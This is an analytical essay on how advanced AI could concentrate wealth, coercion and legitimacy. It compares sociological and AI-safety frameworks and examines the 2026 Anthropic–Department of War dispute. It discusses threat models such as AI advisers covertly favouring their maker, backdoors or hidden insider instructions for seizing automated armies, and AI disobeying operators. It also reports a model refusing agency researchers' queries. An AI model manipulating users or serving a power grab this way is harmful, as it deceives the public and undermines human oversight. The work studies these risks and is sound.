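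A fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours describes AI advice to both officials and the public. A president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. A council that runs on one of the companies' systems produces economic models that predict disaster if he blocks it, and he gives up. Citizens who ask their personal AI advisers, most of which are made by the same two companies, are told that the merger serves the national interest. The scenario depends on people having few other sources to check. With several independent AI suppliers and a working press, someone would probably notice that one company's advisers always favoured that company.

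### Support earned by delivering prosperity

People might also support whoever makes them rich, with no deception involved. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines elections in a country where nobody has a job and the candidate who offers the best state benefits wins. In this scenario, biased AI systems help party insiders choose candidates who approve of the big technology companies. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and where to invest.

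Whether prosperity could give a ruler the right to rule is a philosophical question. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought a state must provide security, stability and the conditions for cooperation, and must also justify to the people it rules how it does so. He called this second requirement the "basic legitimation demand". A regime that made everyone rich but refused to explain why its leaders could never be replaced would not meet it.

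If an AI company paid most of a country's taxes and the government distributed the money, it is unclear who would get the credit. Voters might thank the government. CBS News found in September that Americans expected medical and scientific breakthroughs from AI but still thought that on balance it created more problems than it solved. Being liked for one thing can still help an actor win trust in another. In Pew's survey, 57% of Peruvians with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavourable view. But in Weber's terms, support given in return for money is self-interest, which he expected to hold a social order together less reliably than faith in its legitimacy, and a long recession would show whether people had any other reason to support the regime.

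### Weakening the rivals

As in the town with the court and the newspaper, an actor can gain relative standing because others lose theirs. Hadshar expects AI-powered organisations to compete partly by turning public opinion against their opponents. Institutions could also be weakened without anyone planning it. The Reuters Institute's *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”* argues that AI answers will starve the institutions whose reporting they draw on. People who get the answer from a chatbot have less reason to visit the newspaper that uncovered it, so the newspaper earns less and can pay fewer reporters. AI companies would then control more of how news reaches people, and there would be less reporting to check their claims against.

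Distrust of one institution doesn't automatically benefit another. Americans in 2026 distrusted both Congress and the AI companies, and no company had gained any lawmaking authority. But somebody has to have the final say. If people stopped accepting court rulings, disputes would still need settling, and whoever controlled the police and the army would be most likely to settle them. Weaker courts and legislatures would therefore probably help a head of government much more directly than they would help a technology company.

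### If the ruler's AI creates the belief

Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the deepest kind of power shapes what people want. *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) traces how he reached this view. Dahl looked for power in open decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added control over which issues come up for decision, and Lukes added influence over perceptions and preferences. A company that wants to build a data centre near a town might win a council vote against angry residents, keep the plan off the council's agenda, or shape residents' views so thoroughly that nobody thinks to object.

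Tumin and Edelmann think AI adds a fourth kind, "pre-emptive power", in which systems act on forecasts before anyone makes a visible decision. Their examples include software that ranks the cases in an investigator's queue. Much of this looks like faster, less visible control of the agenda. Lukes's idea is more relevant to legitimacy, because a ruler can produce the belief that they have the right to rule.

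Critics of Lukes ask how an observer could know that people's real interests differ from what they say they want. His original answer was to consider what people would choose without the powerful actor's influence. This is difficult to establish, and scholars can mistake their own preferences for other people's real interests.

Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) proposes a narrower principle, that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. A dictator who jails every critic can't cite the resulting lack of criticism as proof that he should rule.

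Taken literally, the principle covers only coercion, and a persuasive chatbot doesn't coerce anyone. A ruler who banned all other AI systems and newspapers would clearly violate it, but one whose AI was merely the most popular might not. If the principle covered every influence a ruler has on people's beliefs, though, it would rule out too much, since democracies also teach children in state schools that elections are fair. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested an intermediate test: would people give up the belief if they understood how they came to hold it? A pupil who learns that the state wrote her civics textbook may still find its arguments convincing. Someone who learns that his assistant was instructed to praise the president and omit anything that contradicted the praise has lost much of his reason for believing what it told him.

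If a ruler's AI made people believe he had a right to rule, he would still have descriptive legitimacy in Weber's sense. People would obey him willingly, and he would need fewer police. He might even pass Beetham's tests, because the AI could also change the shared beliefs that justify the rules, and people would then sincerely vote for him. Their belief would no longer be evidence that he had a right to rule, though he might still have one, for example because he won a fair election before the AI existed. But outsiders could learn much less from elections and opinion polls about whether people had good reason to accept him.

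The persuasion experiments show that such influence can be detected with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues compared participants with people who had talked about something else, so they could measure how far AI had changed participants' views even though the participants were poor judges of what it told them. Most of the effect faded once participants returned to their ordinary lives, where they presumably heard other views. If everyone relied on the same ruler's AI for news and advice, researchers would have no comparable control group, and the effect might not fade, because people would hear the same case again the next day.

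## Which frameworks keep the forms of power apart

A ruler who used AI to make people believe in his right to rule would gain legitimacy, which neither money nor soldiers could give him directly. Researchers are more likely to notice this gain if they list legitimacy as a separate form of power. Sociologists and economists drew up several lists of the forms of power long before AI was a concern, and writers on AI have either borrowed from them or made their own. Some lists classify what an actor can hold, while others classify the routes to power or the restraints on it.

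### Weber, Mann and Boulding

Weber's *Class, Status, Party* describes three ways a community distributes power. People belong to the same class if their property or skills give them similar chances in the market. They belong to the same status group if others show them similar honour. Parties are organisations that people form to achieve certain ends, as the University of Regina's *Sociology 250* explains.

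Weber separated class from status because people can have one without the other. He thought the typical big speculator deliberately gave up honour. A rich American who played billiards with his clerk at their club had to treat him as an equal, so people of different classes could share a status. But Weber also wrote that property brings honour in the long run "with extraordinary regularity". If he was right, AI executives who keep their fortunes may eventually recover from their terrible poll ratings in 2026.

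Weber's scheme of class, status and party has no separate category for coercion, because a party can pursue its ends with violence, money or speeches. Status means honour, a kind of public standing, and doesn't include legitimacy, the right to command, which Weber covered in a separate theory of tradition, charisma and legality. Textbooks often shorten class, status and party to "wealth, prestige and power", which is confusing because all three are meant to be parts of power.

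In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann named four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. He distinguished them by the organisation each one needs. Churches and movements organise meaning and norms, firms and markets organise production and exchange, armies organise violence, and states regulate a territory from a centre. Many writers had treated military power as part of the state's power. Mann separated the two because many states in history had no monopoly on force, and because armies usually have their own organisation even inside a state. Under his framework, a company with its own robot army would have military power without being a state. A bank regulator, which has no troops, still has political power.

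Mann's scheme separates wealth from coercion but has no category for legitimacy. A belief that the king has the right to rule is ideological because it is a shared norm, but it supports an office, which is political.

In *Three Faces of Power* (1989), the economist Kenneth Boulding classifies power by why people comply. He distinguishes threat, exchange and integrative power, which works through respect, loyalty or love. A mayor who wants shopkeepers to observe a curfew could threaten them, pay them or rely on their respect for her office. Boulding thought that neither threats nor payments would achieve much without legitimacy, which he included in integrative power. His categories describe relationships more than actors, since the same army threatens its enemies, pays its soldiers and depends on their loyalty.

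Boulding's integrative power is wider than legitimacy, because a friend's request can move someone who doesn't think the friend has any right to command. His scheme also does not easily account for hidden influence. If a chatbot leaves out bad news about a candidate without saying so, the user has received no threat or payment and may feel no loyalty to the company that made the chatbot. Boulding also sorted power by its results, into destructive, productive and integrative. His productive power, the ability to make things, is closer to goal-achieving capacity than anything in Weber's or Mann's scheme.

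### Frameworks that sort the forms themselves

The LessWrong map applies Mann's four sources of power to AI almost unchanged. It keeps them apart because they are surprisingly independent in practice, though people can sometimes convert one into another. For example, a powerful FBI official may struggle to become very rich or famous. The map also identifies a separate cause of concentration for most of the sources. Automation moves income from workers to owners, drones replace soldiers, and persuasive chatbots and recommender systems (which choose what people see online) shape opinion.

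Political power is hard to separate from the other three forms. The map describes it as largely "downstream" of them because they all tend to turn into it. Adding up an actor's power under the four headings might therefore count the same advantage twice, once as money and once as the influence the money bought.

Stead and Hobbs have a similar list, but they use it to sort the ways most people could lose power. They class coups and corporate capture of public bodies as political. Their economic category includes lost wages and a supplier's ability to dictate terms to a government that can't manage without its AI. Coercive and military disempowerment includes automated enforcement and a decisive military lead over other countries. Epistemic and ideological disempowerment covers censorship, manipulation and unequal access to AI analysis.

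Stead and Hobbs's categories separate wealth from coercion in principle, though surveillance appears under both the political and the coercive headings. A supplier that dictates terms is also hard to place, because a threat to switch off a hospital's systems can be coercive without any use of force. Stead and Hobbs acknowledge that their categories may overlap and may be incomplete. They include "technological" power in their opening list of examples but not in their definition, perhaps because technology is a means to the other kinds.

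Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go furthest in separating the forms. They list five:

- economic power, the ability to allocate or withhold resources
- epistemic power, control over data and over what counts as fact
- narrative power, influence over how people interpret the facts
- authoritative power, the ability to command because people recognise one's legitimacy
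- physical power, the use or threat of force

They pair each of these with four actors: the people, the state, enterprises and, more controversially, AI itself. In their view an AI system is an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. A market wouldn't qualify, because it has no boundaries or decisions of its own. They don't claim that AI is conscious, and compare its status with that of companies, which the law came to treat as actors without attributing minds to them.

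The five forms of power overlap more than the list suggests. The paper's table of who holds each form places the police under both the authoritative and the physical power of the state. That is reasonable, since most people obey a police officer partly because of her office and partly because she can arrest them. The distinction between epistemic and narrative power is weaker. The paper says that epistemic power determines what counts as fact, but it defines narrative power as the ability to shape "knowledge" as well as opinion.

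### Frameworks that sort routes, institutions and checks

80,000 Hours distinguishes three routes by which a few people could end up making all the important decisions. In a power grab, people seize control of existing institutions. Economic forces make some actors rich enough to influence or bypass those institutions, and epistemic interference stops everyone else from understanding what is happening and resisting it.

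These routes don't match the forms of power one to one. Coercion is one method of carrying out a power grab, which can also use money or other advantages. The profile's examples include corporate takeovers as well as military coups. A power grab could also succeed through superhuman strategy and persuasion, without an army. Economic forces match wealth more closely, although they also include the possibility that whoever leads in AI reaches space first and claims its resources.

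*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also lists mechanisms, but it lists military power grabs and economic concentration separately. A military power grab might work through political subversion, a software backdoor, an insider's hidden instructions or a cyberattack. A cyberattack could give the attacker control of an automated army, whereas most attacks on an army only weaken it. The boundary between wealth and coercion is clear here, because someone who stole an army this way could gain enormous coercive capacity without owning much.

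*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides concentration of power by who holds it. Companies gain power through data and computing capacity, and states gain it through surveillance and automated government. This division is useful for deciding whom to regulate, but it could lead readers to assume that companies hold only wealth and that only states hold coercive power. A company that ran a country's automated police would be hard to classify.

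In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues divide society into the economy, culture and states. They argue that these systems have served people partly because they needed people to run them, and that this could change as AI takes over the work. Wealth falls mostly under the economy and force mostly under states. The framework can describe an outcome that nobody planned and that left no small group better off, so it covers a shift of power to AI as well as a concentration of power.

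*Gradual Disempowerment* also emphasises that trouble in one system can spread to the others. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is less secure if the systems depend on one another. Chip factories and data centres need working courts, roads and electricity, so a badly weakened state might slow AI progress.

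Hadshar's notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, start from the checks that currently constrain powerful people. She draws on the ideas of Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, without claiming to represent her views. Formal checks include law and elections. Hard-power checks exist because capital, military force and the ability to earn money are spread among several actors, who can resist one another. Soft checks include access to information and the advantage that truth often has over lies.

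Hadshar deliberately merges wealth and coercion in this framework. She thinks automating labour would concentrate both, since it would reduce the need for workers and soldiers. The one exception she allows is that an actor who quickly developed much better weapons than everyone else could concentrate military force before automation had spread.

Hadshar found the checks easier to reason with than "the economy, culture, states", partly because they make it obvious that losing one check endangers the rest. They also draw attention to changes around a powerful actor. A company could become much more dangerous because the courts had stopped working, even if it got no richer and bought no weapons. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar suggested that laws, elections and strikes could all still formally exist but no longer constrain an elite with powerful AI.

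### The frameworks compared

| Framework | What it divides | Wealth | Coercion | Legitimacy | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber | Class, status and party | Class | One method a party may use | In a separate theory; status is only standing | Force as a form of its own |
| Mann | Sources of power, by type of organisation | Economic | Military | Ideological and political | General ability to get things done |
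| Boulding | Reasons people comply | Exchange | Threat | Part of integrative power | Influence that people don't notice |
| LessWrong map | Mann's sources, applied to AI | Economic | Military | Ideological and political | AI that disobeys its operators |
| Stead and Hobbs | Ways people lose power | Economic | Coercive and military, partly political | Political and epistemic | Harm from power that nobody uses |
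| 80,000 Hours | Routes to control | Economic forces | Mostly power grabs | No clear place | Whether people accept the new rulers |
| *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* | Checks on power | Hard power | Hard power | Formal and soft checks | The difference between money and force |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Social systems | Economy | States | Culture and states | Which people, if any, gain |
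| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Forms of power and actors | Economic | Physical, partly authoritative | Authoritative | Countries that aren't liberal democracies |

Most of the frameworks separate wealth from coercion, but for different reasons. Mann separates them because they need different organisations, Boulding because they give people different reasons to comply, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* because they arise through different mechanisms. It is reassuring that such different approaches draw roughly the same line. Where Hadshar merges the two, she is predicting that automation will concentrate both, which could happen even if they are distinct.

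The frameworks separate goal-achieving capacity less clearly than either of these. 80,000 Hours treats it as a cause that operates before the three routes begin. The other frameworks mostly spread it across their economic and military headings. A laboratory that could cure malaria but had little money and no troops would therefore count for very little in most rows of the table.

### Where legitimacy goes

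Writers rarely seem to give legitimacy its own category. Of the six AI frameworks in the table, only the one by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues has one. Among the older schemes, the nearest equivalent is Boulding's integrative power.

In the other frameworks, neither the political nor the epistemic headings directly cover legitimacy, meaning whether people believe that a particular ruler has the right to rule. The political headings mainly cover offices and procedures, such as who won the election or staged the coup, and the epistemic headings cover how people form beliefs in general. It is therefore less accurate to say that these frameworks split legitimacy between political and epistemic power.

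Suppose two generals seize power in neighbouring countries. Most people in one country accept the new government, while the other government needs soldiers on every corner. Stead and Hobbs would put both coups under political disempowerment. They could add that one general had manipulated public opinion, but if people accepted him simply because the old government was corrupt, they would have no heading for the difference. The difference matters because the accepted general needs fewer soldiers and will probably be harder to remove.

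Writers on AI may leave legitimacy out because they think of it as a defence of the existing order, not as something a would-be dictator could accumulate. According to the LessWrong map, democracies prevent coups less by setting armed forces against one another than through legitimacy, which acts as a focal point because officers can expect their colleagues to support the legitimate government. Professional norms and the spread of veto powers also help. But an elected leader who took over a democracy from within would start with a great deal of legitimacy.

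Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' category is really authority, the power to command, which legitimacy supports. They trace a state's authority to its constitution and laws, a company's to competition and contracts, and the people's to voting and collective action. AI gets what they call "delegated procedural legitimacy", because people who rely on its judgements accept them as efficient and neutral.

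The paper considers this kind of legitimacy fragile and gives an example from Britain. After school exams were cancelled in 2020, the government used an algorithm to assign grades. It marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools on the basis of past results, and after a public outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments. The paper says that such a failure can also damage the institution that delegated the decision. That may be so, but ministers could abandon the algorithm because the decision was still theirs. The algorithm's authority came only from them, and the paper itself calls AI's legitimacy entirely derivative.

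The AI frameworks rarely include normative legitimacy as a category. They describe what people accept and mostly leave open whether people should accept it. That is probably enough to predict who will get their way, but judging whether an AI-backed government deserves obedience requires something closer to Beetham's tests or Williams's principle.

### One AI adviser under three frameworks

Suppose most of a country's voters and officials consult the same company's AI before making important decisions. The company earns ordinary profits and owns no weapons, and elections and courts work as before. Whether its power counts as concentrated depends on the framework and on what the advice is like:

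| Framework | Fair advice | Advice that favours the company by accident | Advice that favours the company on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stead and Hobbs | Power acquired, but nobody disempowered | Unclear | Epistemic disempowerment, and political if officials follow it |
| 80,000 Hours | No interference, but a risky dependence | Epistemic interference | Epistemic interference |
| Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Epistemic, narrative and authoritative power | The same | The same |

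Stead and Hobbs's definition of power concentration applies only if the company exercises its power in a way that disempowers others. Fair advice doesn't do this, however many people follow it. Accidental bias is a difficult case because people may lose influence over decisions without anyone trying to take it from them. Even deliberate bias wouldn't meet their definition of extreme concentration until it severely disempowered a majority and became entrenched. Dependence on the company could contribute to that if the country could no longer govern without the company's AI.

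80,000 Hours explicitly includes advisers that favour their maker because nobody thought carefully about how training might skew them, so it counts accidental bias more readily than Stead and Hobbs do. However, it doubts that epistemic interference alone would lead to extreme concentration of power. It worries instead that misled voters would fail to stop a power grab or a growing concentration of wealth.

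For Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, the power is there from the beginning, because people rely on the AI to tell them what is true and officials have delegated their judgement to it. If officials can't easily bypass the system, it also counts as an actor alongside the company. Treating the AI as an actor could hide the most important fact in the example, that the company decides how to train it. The paper's table lists proprietary algorithms and information gatekeeping among the powers of enterprises, so a careful reader could still see this, but someone who asked only what "AI" was doing might miss it.

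The verdicts lead to different remedies. If the problem is bias, auditors can test the advice, and a clean result is reassuring. But a clean result offers little reassurance if the problem is reliance itself, because the company could change the system next month. The remedy would then be to use several suppliers and keep officials who could still do the work without any of them.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues seem right about when the power begins. If power is a capacity, a company that could sway a nation's decisions and get away with it has power before it does so. They are less convincing about the form of that power, because authority stays with the people who sign the decisions, as it does with the official who grants licences on an AI's advice.

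The company's influence also depends on who directs the AI. If voters can choose its sources and officials can fine-tune it (train it further on their own material), one company may supply everyone without deciding what the AI tells them. None of the three frameworks has a separate heading for who directs the AI, although this could matter more than market share.

### Few categories or many

More categories mean more work. If a framework has *n* forms of power and each might turn into any of the others, the number of possible conversions is

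*n*(*n* − 1)

A framework with three forms of power has 6 possible conversions from one form to another, while one with four has 12 and one with five has 20. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues combine five forms with four actors, so their table needs 20 entries just to describe who holds what, without covering how one entry affects another. With more forms, writers can also easily count the police or a surveillance system twice, under two different forms.

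Some forms of power might also add nothing to a forecast. In the comments on Hadshar's notes, one reader argued that ideology follows material incentives, so a society that no longer needed most people would soon find reasons to stop supporting them. If that is always true, legitimacy has no independent effect, and a researcher could forecast from hard power alone. Another reader replied that Norway became rich from oil without becoming significantly more authoritarian. He admitted that this was a single case, and oil provides a far smaller share of Norway's income than AI might one day provide of a whole economy's. Still, the case shows that institutions can survive a large change in where a country's money comes from.

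The main argument for more categories is that different forms of power need different remedies, as with the malaria laboratory and the militia. The LessWrong map suggests different remedies for different sources of power. For armies and government offices, it proposes requiring several people to approve important actions and training AI to follow the law. For ideological power, one of its suggestions is proof of personhood, which lets people online check that they are dealing with a human.

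Hadshar's heading of hard power covers both wealth and coercion, so a billionaire who buys an army still has the same kind of power. If wealth and coercion have separate headings, the purchase counts as converting one into the other, which a government can try to prevent.

The founder of Formation Research, which studies how societies could get locked into bad outcomes, calls his taxonomy in *Here Are The Pathways* somewhat arbitrary. But he focuses on concentrated and stable states of the world because they share properties that interventions can target. This suggests that two forms of power deserve separate categories if an actor can gain one without the other and if limiting them requires different measures.

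Wealth and coercion are clearly separate forms of power. Legitimacy and political office are also separate, since a usurper can hold an office that most people think belongs to someone else, and stronger palace guards won't settle who has the right to it. Epistemic and narrative power are harder to separate. An auditor can check whether a chatbot gives the correct voting deadline more easily than whether it blames the right party for inflation. However, the same company usually controls both answers, and competition from other suppliers would help with both, so most purposes probably don't need the distinction.

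A framework can cover both the routes to power and the forms of power gained. A coup is a route, and after a successful one a researcher can still ask what the new ruler has gained. He may control the army and the treasury while most of the country considers his rule illegitimate. 80,000 Hours makes the related point that seizing one government leaves every other government in place, so it could fall far short of control over all the important decisions.

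## Whether the forms of power would stay separate under advanced AI

People who say that wealth, coercive capacity and legitimacy are separate forms of power may mean one of three things. They may mean that the concepts are different, since a successful coup leader can have money and force without legitimacy. They may mean that different actors have held different forms of power. Or they may be predicting that this will continue once AI can do most work. The first claim would be true even if one person held every form of power. The prediction is much less certain, and it could be wrong even if the other two claims are right.

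### One form without the others

Enormous wealth did not protect Mikhail Khodorkovsky or Jack Ma from the state. Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and had been funding opposition parties when armed agents arrested him in October 2003. A court convicted him of fraud and tax evasion, and he spent ten years in prison. A state-owned rival ended up with the main production unit of his oil company, Yukos. In October 2020 Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they stopped a share sale that was about to raise more than $34 billion for his payments company, Ant Group. He later gave up control of Ant.

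Myanmar's army has had coercive power without broad legitimacy. When it seized power in February 2021, doctors, teachers and railway workers went on strike rather than serve it. It kept the capital but lost large areas to armed opponents. The Dalai Lama has had neither an army nor a territory since he fled Tibet in 1959, yet many Tibetans still revere him. China's government insists on approving his successor, which suggests that his standing matters to it.

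These cases show that different people or organizations can hold the different forms of power, but not that they usually do. The British East India Company combined several forms. By the nineteenth century it had a private army, governed territory and collected taxes (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*). The British government took over its possessions in 1858, after a rebellion. All five examples also come from a world in which rulers and companies needed many people to work and fight for them, so they are weak evidence about a world in which machines could do both.

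### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, was in a dispute with the US government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

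That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The department did not want a supplier to have a say in its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

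On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said he had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the restrictions.

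Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) called the designation "legally unsound" and said the government had never publicly applied it to an American company. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read the letter as much narrower than Hegseth's post, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. Also on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "we are very close here."

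The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures on 26 March, but the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. The appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to its order, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

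Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August, finding that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them in public. By then the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivering it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority therefore did not require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude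 had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and accepted that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too. The two courts also disagreed about motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and found "no causal connection" with Anthropic's public statements.

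On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists the case as still open in November. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban, but the department can exclude Claude from its own contracts.

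### What money, law, technology and reputation achieved

Anthropic could afford to refuse. The $200 million agreement was small beside the "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue that it feared losing if the full ban stood. The ban was dangerous because it reached other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Investors were less worried. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share and closed that day at $97.17, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the shares lost most of that gain in early trading the next day, when Michael said on television that the company was still a risk. Even with this money, Anthropic could not regain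 the defence work.

Both sides achieved much more through legal authority. Agencies from the Treasury to NASA began dropping Claude within days of two social media posts. Lin, who commands no troops, then blocked the ban with a written order. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

Anthropic had limited technical control over how the department used Claude. Once the model was running on the department's systems, the company could not see what users asked, change the model or switch it off. Its two red lines were only promises in a contract. But Anthropic still decided how to train the next model, which gave it some bargaining power. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity, while government lawyers defended in court the department's designation of Anthropic as a risk. Segal notes in *The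 AI Balance of Power* that the military was using Claude in its operations in Iran even as the department made that designation.

It is hard to identify anything that public standing achieved. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief from 17 former senior officials who supported a rehearing, and Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that Catholic theologians also supported one. Both groups can only try to persuade the judges. If Lin is right, Anthropic was punished for speaking out, though speaking out also gave the company a free-speech claim.

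The two sides agreed about legitimacy more than their language suggested. Trump wrote that decisions about war belong to the commander-in-chief, and Amodei had written the day before that they belong to the department, not to private companies. They disagreed about whether a supplier may attach conditions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, presents the government's view that a company may decline government business, but that a vendor the military depends on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

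Under Nozick's conditions, the department tried to coerce Anthropic but failed, because the company kept both restrictions despite the punishment. The threat did not make every competitor give way either. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If those terms are as strict as they sound, the department accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal.

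Nobody held every form of power in this dispute, partly because Hegseth could buy AI elsewhere. If Claude had been the only model good enough for the work, he would have had a much stronger reason to use the law to take it.

### States and companies as partners

Companies and governments often strengthen each other. Singh and Reuel sort these relationships into four types, according to which side acts and whether it strengthens or weakens the other. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, strengthens its government by censoring what the government wants censored and supplying models for surveillance. The US government has strengthened OpenAI and its partners by supporting Stargate, their plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. The European Union weakens companies when it fines them up to 6% of turnover for breaking its rules on online platforms. Meta weakened Russia's control of the news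 until Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022.

Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no numerical measure of power and that their cases come almost entirely from the largest powers, so their study can't show which type is most common. It does suggest that the forms of power could converge without a conflict in which one side defeats the other. A government with an army and a company with the best AI could remain formally separate but work together so closely that nobody could use one to check the other. Segal thinks China is closer to this than the United States, because the Communist Party sets the strategy and directs private companies towards it.

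### The argument for convergence

The argument that advanced AI would bring the forms together has three premises:

1. Economic output, force and persuasion all come to depend on AI labour.
2. That labour depends on a few models and a few clusters of computers.
3. Whoever controls these leads in every form of power.

Whoever controlled the leading AI models would then gain several forms of power directly. They would not have to spend money to get soldiers, because the same models could run factories, drones and media campaigns.

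How far this goes depends on how much of each form relies on AI. In a simple sketch, an actor's share of a form of power is

share = *d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *b*

where *d* is the part of that form that depends on AI labour, *a* is the actor's share of AI labour and *b* is its share of everything else the form requires. Suppose a company controls 60% of AI labour but only 1% of the other means of force, such as bases, weapons and trained troops. A government controls 5% of the AI labour and 50% of the rest.

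| How much force depends on AI | Company's share of force | Government's share of force |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 45.5% |
| 50% | 30.5% | 27.5% |
| 90% | 54.1% | 9.5% |

The company overtakes the government when a little under half of military strength depends on AI. But the sketch assumes that AI labour and the other means add up. If a drone needs both a good model and an airfield, whoever owns the airfields can stop it from flying. The government might also change the company's 60% by law, and the threat to use the Defense Production Act was an attempt at something like that.

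### Does everything come to depend on AI labour?

Legitimacy is the clearest exception, because it consists of what people believe, and AI labour can't directly produce those beliefs, however much of it there is. People can use AI to try to persuade others, but most of the persuasive effect faded in the experiments. Having some of the world's best models has also not made AI companies popular with American voters.

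This objection is sound, but only partly reassuring. Myanmar's generals suffered from their lack of legitimacy because they needed railway workers and recruits. A junta with robots to do those jobs would be just as illegitimate, but it might hardly suffer for it. Legitimacy would then remain separate from wealth and force but would no longer restrain the people who held them, which would be a serious loss.

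### How few models and clusters?

By one measure, computing power is very concentrated. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of linked AI chips) and China about 15%. But within the industry, Nvidia, TSMC and the three big cloud companies dominate different stages, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of the computing power they use. Google comes closest to doing everything itself. It designs chips, runs data centres and trains leading models, but it too relies on outside factories.

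Data centres also need electricity. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that data centres' electricity demand will more than double by 2030, to around 945 terawatt-hours a year, and suggest that a state could threaten to disconnect a company from its grid. In the United States most customers buy power from private utilities, so the government would probably have to act through regulators. Either way, an AI company that wanted to defy everyone else would need its suppliers to cooperate.

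Competition between developers also makes convergence harder. Hegseth could stop using Claude because other companies sold models he considered good enough. How long such alternatives remain available depends on how someone might gain a lead. Stead and Hobbs distinguish a lead that grows gradually, one that appears rapidly because AI has begun to improve itself, and one that someone gains instantly by hacking or seizing a system. Rivals have time to respond to a gradual lead, but much less if a developer automates its research first. A thief could copy the best model without having been ahead beforehand.

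### Does control of AI bring the rest?

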